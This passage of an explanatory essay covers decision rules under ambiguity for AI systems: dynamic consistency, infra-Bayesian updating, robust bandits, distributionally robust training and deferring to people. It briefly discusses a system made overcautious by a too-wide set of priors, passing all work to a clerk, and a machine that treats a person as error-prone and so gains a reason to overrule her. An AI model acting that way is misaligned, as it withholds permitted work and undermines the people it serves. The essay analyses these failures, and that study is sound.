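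On this view, the agent contradicts herself only if she prepares for one bookie before the observation and the other after it. Few systems face a real bookie, but developers can ask whether anything that determines the answers could respond to the observation. If the forms are already in a pile, nothing can, so Grünwald and Halpern's first game is the better model.

### Keeping to the plan or enlarging the set

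The simplest remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. The urn player decides to bet on black or yellow and does not reconsider when she hears "not yellow". This is easier for software than for a person, but the developers have to anticipate every observation that matters. As *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) summarises Hanany and Klibanoff's work, dynamic consistency also makes updating depend on past choices and on which options were available, not just on the evidence. Two players with the same priors and the same news may bet on different colours because one of them would have won $100 if the ball had been yellow.

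The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a different solution in 2003. They showed that a maximin agent who updates every prior is dynamically consistent if her set of priors is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one prior's probabilities for the possible pieces of news with the probabilities that other priors in the set give after each piece. Each piece of news can use a different prior.

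The urn's set of priors fails the test. One prior gives "not yellow" a probability of 1, and another makes red certain once yellow is ruled out. Combining these two probabilities gives a distribution in which every ball is red, although the player knows that only 30 of the 90 are. Bastianello and colleagues propose adding all such combinations to the set, which produces its rectangular hull. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" then each range from 1/3 to 1, in any combination.

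| Bet | Lowest probability, original set | Lowest probability, rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The player now prefers red or yellow to black or yellow from the beginning, so the news no longer reverses her preference. But she also ignores the known number of red balls. She even prefers a bet on red, which wins one time in three, to a bet on black or yellow, which wins two times in three. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and attribute it to the ambiguity added by the way the news will arrive. They also quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who disagree and think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. In this urn, the opposing view is more persuasive, because the player becomes consistent by ignoring something she knows for certain.

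Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the player will first hear whether the ball is red, her original set is already rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and she knows nothing about how the other 60 balls divide. A developer who relies on a rectangular set must therefore know what the system will observe and when. When several players learn different things, the requirements can conflict. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) presents a game showing that rectangular sets cannot guarantee consistency in general.

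Some statisticians keep the set of beliefs unchanged and minimise the worst expected loss separately for each result they might observe. This method, conditional minimax, is often easier to compute than a complete plan. But Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that it is equivalent to judging plans by the set's rectangular hull, which may include beliefs that the decision maker had ruled out.

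In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the population that will receive the policy differs from this by at most 1, and the decision maker believes it averages zero. An average of −3 in the bad case must therefore be paired with an average of 3 in the good case, and always approving the policy is worth zero under every prior. If a perfectly accurate study will reveal which case is true, conditional minimax uses the worst effect in each case, which is −3 in the bad case and 1 in the good case. Always approving is then worth −1 on average and ranks below always rejecting, even though no prior in the original set combines −3 with 1.

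Lim recommends conditional minimax only when the ambiguity is entirely about things the data cannot distinguish. For instance, if the decision maker dropped her belief about the zero average, she could combine −3 with 1 without contradicting herself. In all other cases, Lim treats the rule that evaluates whole plans as the benchmark.

### Carrying forward the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesians want an agent that can update as it goes and still keep to its original plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* calls this dynamic consistency, makes it the first requirement, and reports finding no good update rule for plain sets of environments. It therefore adds a number to each distribution to record the value of possibilities the evidence has ruled out.

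Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in a form that a program can use. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale s and an offset b. It values a return f at

s × E_μ[f] + b

and the agent uses the lowest value over all members. At the start, an ordinary set of priors has s = 1 and b = 0 throughout. After an observation L, each member changes as follows:

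(sμ, b) → (sμL, b + sμ((1 − L)g))

Here L equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the agent's return in each history. The first part keeps the probabilities of the histories that fit, without rescaling them. The second part adds the expected return from the ruled-out histories to the offset.

Suppose a winning bet on the urn is worth 1. Once we know the ball is not yellow, each prior keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and x on black. The offset is 2/3 − x, the probability of yellow under that prior, if the bet would have won on yellow, and zero otherwise.

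| After "not yellow" | Yellow would have won | Yellow would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value of red under prior x | 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x | 1/3 |
| Value of black under prior x | x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 | x |
| Lowest value of red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value of black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Choice | Black | Red |

The agent still makes both of Ellsberg's choices, and the values are the same as before the news. A final step rescales the values so that a certain return of 0 is worth 0 and a certain return of 1 is worth 1. This leaves the first column unchanged and divides every value in the second by 1/3, so red is worth 1 and black is still worth 0. The ranking stays the same because the step treats every option alike. With only one prior, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and after rescaling the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

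The update requires the agent to know g for events that did not occur. In the urn this is easy, because what yellow would have paid is written on the ticket. A deployed system would need to estimate what it would have earned in situations it never met, including the effects of its own choices there. The agent's state after the update also depends on payoffs as well as beliefs, since changing the prize for yellow would change it. Finally, dynamic consistency preserves the original judgement, good or bad, so if the developers chose the wrong set at the start, the update will carry out a plan based on their mistake.

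### Can a trader exploit the reversal?

A standard argument against inconsistent preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave her worse off. Suppose the urn player updates every prior, cares only about money, and holds a ticket that pays $100 on red or yellow. She values it at $33.33 and a ticket on black or yellow at $66.67, so she pays a trader $20 to swap.

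Someone now draws the ball and tells them both whether it is yellow. If it is not, she values her new ticket at nothing and the old one at $33.33, so she pays another $20 to change back. She then has the ticket she started with and $40 less. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $100, and she has spent $20 for no benefit. She would have been better off refusing to trade, whatever the ball's colour, and the trader knew nothing that she didn't.

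If she realises in advance that she would trade back, she can avoid the loss by refusing the first exchange. But she then keeps a ticket she values at $33.33 instead of one she values at $66.67. If she already had the better ticket and knew that the trader would offer to swap it after the news, she would pay up to $33.33 to stop anyone from telling her about the ball. A Bayesian would not pay to avoid information that she can ignore.

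A player who commits to her plan, or uses the infra-Bayesian update, accepts the first exchange and refuses the second, so this money pump does not work on her. A critic can object that what yellow would have paid still influences her choice between red and black after yellow has been ruled out. Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children suggests that this is not always foolish. The mother would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, but once the coin has landed she gives it to the winner and does not toss again, because the other child's lost chance still matters to her. It is less clear why a player who only wants money should care what yellow would have paid, except that caring lets her carry out the plan she judged best.

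The money pump is therefore a good objection to an agent who updates every prior and doesn't think ahead, but not to sets of priors in general. Escaping the pump also proves little, because a person who adopts a baseless prior and updates it correctly escapes it too, but will still lose money on average if the prior is wrong.

### One unknown distribution or a new one each time

So far the player has learned about one draw. With a stream of forms, the developers must also decide what their range for p, the share of type X, means. It could mean that one unknown p applies to every form, or that p can vary from form to form anywhere within the range. The developers can learn about later forms from early ones only in the first case.

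Even then, the system may learn nothing from updating every prior. Suppose each prior in the set puts all its probability on one value of p between 0.2 and 0.9, and the first ten forms are all type X. Under the prior for p = 0.2, the chance of this was about one in ten million, but updating still leaves that prior at p = 0.2 because it gives every other value zero probability. The worst case for S, the specialist, therefore remains 51%, and the system keeps using G, the generalist.

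Committing to a plan does not help the maximin rule. Consider using G for the first ten forms and switching to S for the other 90 only if all ten are of type X. If p is 0.9, this plan gets about 9.3 more forms right on average than using G throughout. If p is 0.2, it gets less than a millionth of a form fewer right on average. The maximin rule compares only the worst cases, so it rejects the plan because of that tiny loss.

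One solution is to require every prior to give each possible value of p some minimum probability. Suppose that p is either 0.2 or 0.9 and that the minimum is 1%. The same plan is then better than using G throughout by at least 0.09 forms under every prior, so the maximin rule prefers it. After ten forms of type X, the probability that p is 0.2 is at most 0.003% under every prior.

Another way to update is to discard priors that predicted the data badly. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the best predictors, which is risky after only a few observations. A milder rule keeps every prior that gave the data at least, say, a tenth of the probability the best prior gave it. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* studies rules that lie between keeping every prior and keeping only the most likely ones. These rules apply to any set of priors but lose dynamic consistency.

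The next table compares the two meanings of the range, using the one-tenth threshold. The system learns each form's type after answering it, and all ten forms are type X.

| Forms seen so far | Lowest p kept if p is fixed | Worst case for S, per hundred | Next method if p is fixed | Next method if p may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 51.0 | G | G |
| 2 | 0.28 | 55.7 | G | G |
| 3 | 0.42 | 63.0 | S | G |
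| 5 | 0.57 | 71.2 | S | G |
| 10 | 0.71 | 79.3 | S | G |

If the developers assume a fixed p, the system uses G for three forms and S for the next seven, and gets an average of 8.45 of the ten right. If they assume that p may change, it uses G throughout and averages 6. The first assumption does better here, but the people who submit the forms can exploit it if they can see which method the system uses. They can send mostly type X until the system switches to S and then lower p to 0.2, where G would have been better.

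Neither assumption suits a developer who suspects that p varies, but within a narrower range than 0.2 to 0.9. She wants the system to learn the actual range without assuming that the next p will resemble the last.

### Learning which set is the true one

Work on robust bandits makes this possible. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed, unknown distribution of rewards. Regret is the difference between what the best arm would have earned on average and what the learner earned. A good learner's regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

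Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis, replaces each arm's distribution with a credal set. A hypothesis assigns such a set to every arm, and one hypothesis in a known class is true. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. If V* is the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, then

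regret over T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

The learner has to do about as well as a maximin agent who was told the true hypothesis, but it doesn't have to match someone who could foresee the adversary's choices.

Suppose the developers have two hypotheses about the forms. Under the wide one, p can change from form to form between 0.2 and 0.9, and under the narrow one, only between 0.6 and 0.9. G gives the best guarantee under the wide hypothesis, 60%, and S gives the best under the narrow one, 73%. A learner might start with S and go back to G if S falls clearly below 73% over many forms. It never needs to predict the next p. Under the wide hypothesis, a low value can still follow a run of high ones, but the learner has no reason to change while S keeps achieving 73%.

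*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows the adversary's choices to depend on everything that has happened so far. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it may have only a set of distributions for the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier. The learner also benefits if the environment is more favorable than the worst case its hypothesis allows. If p is always 0.8, both hypotheses about the forms are true, and a learner with low regret under each must average close to 73% in the long run.

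Researchers who study adversarial environments usually compare the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems with several steps per episode in which regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Comparing the learner with the guaranteed value avoids this, but a learner with no regret by this measure may still have missed large gains.

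Their framework covers both single choices and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act over a sequence of states. For problems with a finite table of states and actions, they prove that regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of episodes, improving on an earlier bound that grew as T to the power 2/3. They also improve Kosoy's result for linear problems, where the bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square. These results concern how much experience a learner needs, and they do not supply an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time.

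Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give one for a linear case. Arms and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the arm and the average outcome must satisfy. The adversary may choose any distribution whose average fits the equations. A further condition rules out equations whose solutions only graze the edge of the outcome ball.

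The algorithm starts by assuming that the adversary has few options. It picks the arm with the best worst case under that assumption, with a penalty for outcomes it considers implausible, and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome shows that the adversary has more options than assumed, the algorithm enlarges its estimate and picks again. Each correction enlarges the estimate by at least a constant factor, so the number of corrections grows only with the logarithm of T. A first version plays each arm it picks for a fixed number of rounds and has regret of order T to the power 2/3. The final version stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against the estimate is strong enough, which reduces regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement. No algorithm can do much better, because the problem includes ordinary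 linear bandits, for which √T is a lower bound.

The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. Small changes to the problem can make it NP-hard, so that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This happens if the outcomes lie in a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

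The simplex result is inconvenient because a simplex is the natural way to represent outcomes in several categories. The screening system avoids the difficulty because it has only a few methods to choose from. With finitely many arms, robust bandits reduce to adversarial bandits, and the standard Exp3 algorithm achieves regret of order √T in polynomial time. The hardness results matter for systems that choose from a very large or continuous range of actions.

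## How to choose and test a rule for an AI system

The developers of the screening system can choose from several rules, some of which select G and others S. Some of these differences disappear once the developers describe the task in enough detail, so they should do that before comparing the rules.

### Seven steps

1. State how payoffs combine over the inputs: whether the client pays for each correct form, leaves after a bad batch, or uses each form to decide one applicant's case. In the last case, the developers may need a minimum accuracy for every type of applicant.

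2. Ask whether the inputs share one distribution. Past batches help to answer this. If half of all forms are of type X and the forms are independent, the number of type X in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. Suppose the records show 15 instead. The variance formula for correlated bets then gives V = (225 − 25)/9,900, or about 0.02, so p has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from batch to batch, and the forms within a batch share a risk.

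3. Ask whether that distribution can shift or respond to the system. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* lists marketing campaigns, natural disasters and entry into new markets among the causes of shifts after deployment. If people respond to the method in use, the developers must estimate p separately for each method, and run each one long enough for people to notice it.

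4. Decide whether a defensible prior exists. With a fee per correct form, the developers don't need to agree on a whole prior, because the choice between G and S depends only on whether the average of p is above 0.364. If earlier clients' shares of type X average 0.6 and nobody can give a reason to expect a very different client, that may be enough. If well-informed colleagues propose averages on both sides of 0.364, the developers have no defensible prior for this decision.

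5. See whether the policy can hedge, learn or defer. If T is available, a coin toss between S and T beats G at every p. Feedback or a person who can take over some of the forms may help as well.

6. Compute the choice under each rule that is still in contention.

7. Find the assumption at which the choice flips, and ask how good the evidence for it is.

The fifth step needs care because the value of learning more depends on the rule. Suppose a survey could reveal p exactly before the batch arrives. With a uniform prior from 0.2 to 0.9, the survey is worth about one correct form per hundred, since it changes the choice only when p turns out to be below 0.364. With the prior that gives p = 0.2 a probability of 6/7, it is worth 4.2 forms. Under minimax regret without randomising, it is worth up to nine, because a developer who knows p has no regret. Under the maximin rule it is worth nothing,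 because in the worst case the developer gets 60 forms right with or without it. Developers who plan to use the maximin rule should therefore use some other basis to decide whether to collect data.

The table gives the verdicts on the forms, with p between 0.2 and 0.9 except in the last row.

| Situation and rule | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per correct form, uniform prior | S, by 70.25 to 60 | an average p below 0.364 |
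| Fee per correct form, maximin rule | G, by 60 to 51 | a lowest p above 0.364 |
| Fee per correct form, minimax regret | S, with a largest regret of 9 against 29.5 | a range whose midpoint is below 0.364, or adding T to the menu |
| Fee per correct form, alpha-maxmin with α = 0.6 | S, by 66.4 to 60 | α above 0.77 |
| Client leaves if fewer than 50 are right, uniform prior, one shared p | G, with a 1.7% chance of losing the client against 3.4% | a probability below 49% that the forms share one p, or a cut-off from 54 to 60 |
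| T available, maximin rule, a coin toss for each form | S or T at random, by 67.5 to 60 | a person who chooses the forms after seeing the coin |
| Feedback after each form, fixed p, maximin rule that drops badly fitting priors | G at first, then S after three forms of type X in a row | a p that may change from form to form |
| p is 0.8 under G and 0.25 under S, any rule | G, by 60 to 53.75 | a p above 0.364 under S |

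In the first four rows, each rule compares 0.364 with a different summary of p. The Bayesian rule uses the prior mean, maximin uses the bottom of the range, minimax regret uses the midpoint, and alpha-maxmin uses a weighted average of the two ends. Data bring these summaries closer together. If the developers check 150 forms from the population they will serve and half are of type X, even a 99.9% confidence interval for p starts at about 0.366, just above the 0.364 threshold. All four rules then select S, so the developers don't have to choose among the rules.

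The choice could also go wrong if the true prior lies just outside the set. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a guarantee is robust to small errors in any set of priors if the policy's payoff changes continuously with the unknown state. The average number right under S meets this condition.

### A worst-case agent in small experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested whether a program can follow the infra-Bayesian rule and what benefits this brings. Their agent handles problems with few possible outcomes and no changing state. When its set of priors contained only one, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits, as the theory requires.

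Aryal and colleagues then gave the infra-Bayesian agent a bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. In every round, an unknown mechanism sets the chance of a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent compares the lowest possible chances, so it always pulls arm 2. It would not switch even if arm 1 gave more reward for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive. The agent's worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents they compared it with.

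But each of those Bayesian agents had a prior that put all its weight on one corner of the permitted range, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also select arm 2, which wins 60% of the time on average under that prior, compared with 50% for arm 1. Minimax regret selects arm 2 as well, since the largest shortfall per round is 0.3 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. Because all these rules select the same arm, the experiment can't show which rule is better. If arm 1's range were 0.3 to 0.95, the uniform prior and minimax regret would both select arm 1, and only the maximin rule would still select arm 2.

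Their trap bandit is more informative. One arm wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but it doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and instead plans for the worse case. The greedy Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward.

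| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

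These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of −1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm. In a risky world, a pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm. In a safe world, a pull of the weaker arm yields 0.4 less than a pull of the better one. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median run therefore contains one pull of the trapped arm, and the misled Bayesian's contains 63 or 64. Only a loss of 1,000 is strong evidence of a trap, so the misled agent usually learns about the trap by incurring that loss.

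We can also find the prior at which a Bayesian agent's choice changes. If the agent knows which arm is better and gives a risky world probability q, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3, so the better arm is worth pulling only if q is below 4%. A prior of 10% would have been far from the true 99% but still high enough for the agent to avoid the trap. The developer has to judge whether traps are more or less common than one world in 25, which is easier than estimating their frequency.

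The comparison is also uneven because the prior is badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent's set contains the truth. If that set had left out risky worlds, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trap either. Its caution also reduces its reward when traps are rare, because it still pulls the weaker arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

Another of their experiments used Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the agent may also take an open box containing $1. If the prediction is right with probability a, taking only the closed box pays 10a on average and taking both pays 11 − 10a, so taking only the closed box is better when a is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly at every accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so worst-case reasoning did not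 contribute, and a single-prior agent that evaluates whole policies the same way would do equally well.

Aryal and colleagues presented this work at a conference workshop in 2026. A study of this size can establish that a program can carry out the infra-Bayesian update, that the update reduces to Bayes' rule when it should, and that caution reduces performance by a measurable amount. It can't establish how often deployed systems encounter traps, or whether the method scales to many states and hypotheses, which the researchers leave to future work. They also note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

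### Training a model against its worst case

Developers who train a model themselves can build the worst case into its training. Ordinary training adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on the training data, where loss is a number that measures how bad the errors are. Distributionally robust training minimises the highest average loss over a set of distributions:

choose the model with the smallest value of: max over Q in the set of (average loss under Q)

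This is the maximin rule with loss in place of utility.

One common version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), uses every mixture of a list of subgroups, like the set built earlier from a list of offices. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out, this amounts to minimising the loss of whichever group does worst. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to groups with high losses and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

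The other common version uses a ball around the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) defines its ball by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike a ball defined by relative entropy, this ball can include examples that the data lack.

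In a simple example, a model must use a single number to predict how many minutes a form will take to process. Forms in group A take 10 minutes and forms in group B take 20, and 90% of the training forms are in group A. The loss is the squared error.

| Training | Prediction | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 minutes | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Robust to any mix of A and B | 15 minutes | 25 | 25 | 25 |

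If a share b of the forms in deployment belongs to group B, the ordinary model's average loss is 1 + 80b, while the robust model's is always 25. Robust training therefore gives a lower average loss only if group B makes up more than 30% of the forms. A model trained the ordinary way would also predict 15 minutes if half its training data came from each group, which is the least favourable mix here.

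In the example, robust training is pointless if the model can tell the groups apart, because it can then predict 10 minutes for A and 20 for B, and both kinds of training give the same result. Robust training is wasteful if the model can't tell the groups apart and processing times in group B vary around 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10. No prediction can then reduce the loss on B below 100. Robust training predicts 20 minutes, which raises the loss on A from 1 to 100 and lowers the loss on B from 181 to 100. It fits the prediction entirely to B because B is hard to predict, whether or not B is common.

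Group DRO has produced large gains in tests on photographs. The Waterbirds dataset places pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, so an ordinary model learns to rely on the background. Jo and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary training, Group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group from 62.6% to 90.6%, while average accuracy on the training mix falls from 97.3% to 92.7%. On CelebA, where the model decides whether a celebrity is blond, accuracy on the worst group rises from 47.7% to 89.3%.

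This protection covers changes in the proportions of the groups but not changes within them. Jo and colleagues also trained a model on blond men without glasses and tested it on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%. Their own method, which also allows for some change within each group, reached 72.1%.

Similar training also works on tables of data. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts missing labels from examples given as context. Across five benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 48.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 72.6% with their version of Group DRO. The average over groups also rose, from 73.9% to 79.3%, but it gives rare groups as much weight as common ones, so the gain might be smaller, or absent, on the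 original mix of groups.

They also predicted incomes in three US states, sometimes training in one state and testing in another. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the Group DRO version raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 to 10 points in four of the six settings and lowered it by about 6 points in the other two. In Massachusetts, for example, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning had left the worst group less than 8 points below the average over groups in the two settings that got worse, and at least 13 points below it in the four that improved. Six settings are too few for a firm rule, but measuring this gap first may help in deciding whether to use robust training.

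The set of distributions a rule guards against has to resemble the shift the system will face. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on the Adult dataset after changing the distribution of education levels. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with training against a ball of distributions around the training data, and 56% with Group DRO. Results also depend on how the data is divided into groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some ways of dividing the same data made Group DRO fairer than the baseline, while others reduced worst-group accuracy.

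The broadest comparison, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), is less encouraging. It tested 45 methods on 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular datasets. On these naturally occurring shifts, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than the set of distributions or its radius. In most of the pairs, the relation between inputs and correct answers had changed, whereas research on robust training has concentrated on changes in the inputs. For the screening system, the equivalent would be S falling from 95% to 80% on type X, which no set of values for p takes into account.

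These results are consistent with the large gains on Waterbirds, where the test measures performance on groups the developers had already named, but they are evidence against expecting the same gains under an unknown shift.

Choosing the radius of a ball involves a similar judgement. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the extra loss in the new environment. Enlarging the ball shrinks one part of the bound by bringing the ball closer to the true distribution, but another part grows with the radius. They find that robust training suits developers who know how large a shift may be but not its direction. When developers know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss on the training distribution and limits how fast the loss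 can grow as the distribution moves away.

Robust training can also take longer and reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Group DRO took longer to train than the ordinary method. On one artificial dataset, it raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half, but made the model less confident and less accurate on the majority groups. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) treats a ball as a compromise, because methods designed for the worst single problem can do poorly on typical problems.

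### Signs that the rule or its inputs are wrong

If the set of priors is too large, the system avoids useful work. Suppose it can pass a form to a clerk who is right 98% of the time, and we subtract the value of 0.3 correct forms for her time, so each form she handles is worth 0.68. If p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the maximin rule sends her every form. It does so even if p is always 0.9 and S would get 89.5% right by itself, though the system looks careful to an observer.

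Developers can check for this by using S on a randomly chosen tenth of the forms. This gives at most 0.9 fewer correct forms per hundred than using G throughout. If S gets 84 of its first 100 forms right, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 77% to 91%, and the developers have good reason to narrow the set. The trial may mislead them if people respond to the method in use, because people may not notice a method that handles only a tenth of the forms. In that case, alternating whole weeks of G and S is better.

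A bad prior can instead make the system act confidently and lose. The developer's model that allowed only p = 0.2 and p = 0.9 became certain of 0.2 when the truth was 0.5. It then predicts about 20 forms of type X per hundred, with a standard deviation of 4, while she keeps seeing about 50. She would notice this if she compared the predictions with the counts, but not if she looked only at the model's certainty. She should also check the spread of the predictions. If forms arrive in packets of ten of the same type, the totals per hundred have a standard deviation of about 16, not the 5 that independent forms would give.

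These checks work poorly for rare disasters. In most runs of the trap bandit, the misled agent would see nothing unusual until the first catastrophe, because dozens of safe pulls are likely even in a risky world. In this case, it is more useful to calculate in advance that the agent's choice changes at a 4% probability of a trap than to wait for a prediction to fail.

### Leaving options unranked and asking a person

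A system with a set of priors can choose to rank one option above another only when all its priors agree, and ask a person about the other pairs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses two ways to narrow the options without ranking them all. Maximality rejects an option if some other option is better under every prior. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is the best under at least one prior.

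If only G and S are available and p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, both criteria keep both methods. If T is also available, maximality still keeps G, because neither S nor T beats it at every p. E-admissibility rejects G, because at every p either S or T gets at least 67.5 forms right, so G is never the best method. If the system can also toss a coin to choose between S and T, maximality rejects G too, because that policy beats G at every p. If a sample narrows the range of p to between 0.40 and 0.60, S beats G throughout, so a system with only those two methods can use S without asking anyone.

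The case for asking comes from the AI assistance game, in which a machine tries to serve a person but has incomplete information about her preferences. The machine can act, do nothing, or ask by proposing an action and letting her decide. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth 10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is worth 2 on average. If she always recognises what is good for her, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4.

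A machine that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking, and does worse by asking if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove results of this kind for a machine that infers a person's preferences from her choices. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a machine that used only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her. Machines that also accounted for uncertainty in the estimate sometimes deferred, even when they calculated that uncertainty only approximately.

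Benavoli and colleagues also object to forcing people to choose. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say "I can't compare them". Someone who cares about two conflicting things may weigh them differently from day to day and so reverse her choice. A machine that assumes a single scale of value will treat her as error-prone, which gives it a reason to overrule her. If she can leave the answers unranked, the machine can detect the conflict.

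Their argument concerns uncertainty about what a person values and doesn't directly apply to an unknown input distribution. The client may know no more about p than the system does, in which case her choice between G and S would also be a guess. She can help if she knows what a bad batch would cost her, or if her staff can check a sample of forms.

Asking also takes people's time. In the example, if the person errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4, so it stops being worthwhile when the time each question takes is worth more than 2. A system that leaves most options unranked will ask constantly, and people who receive too many questions may start to approve everything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study agents that could make mistakes they can't undo, for which the usual strategy of trying everything is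 unsafe. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar situations. They show that, under standard assumptions, both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. The result requires a mentor who can help and situations similar enough for the lessons to carry over.
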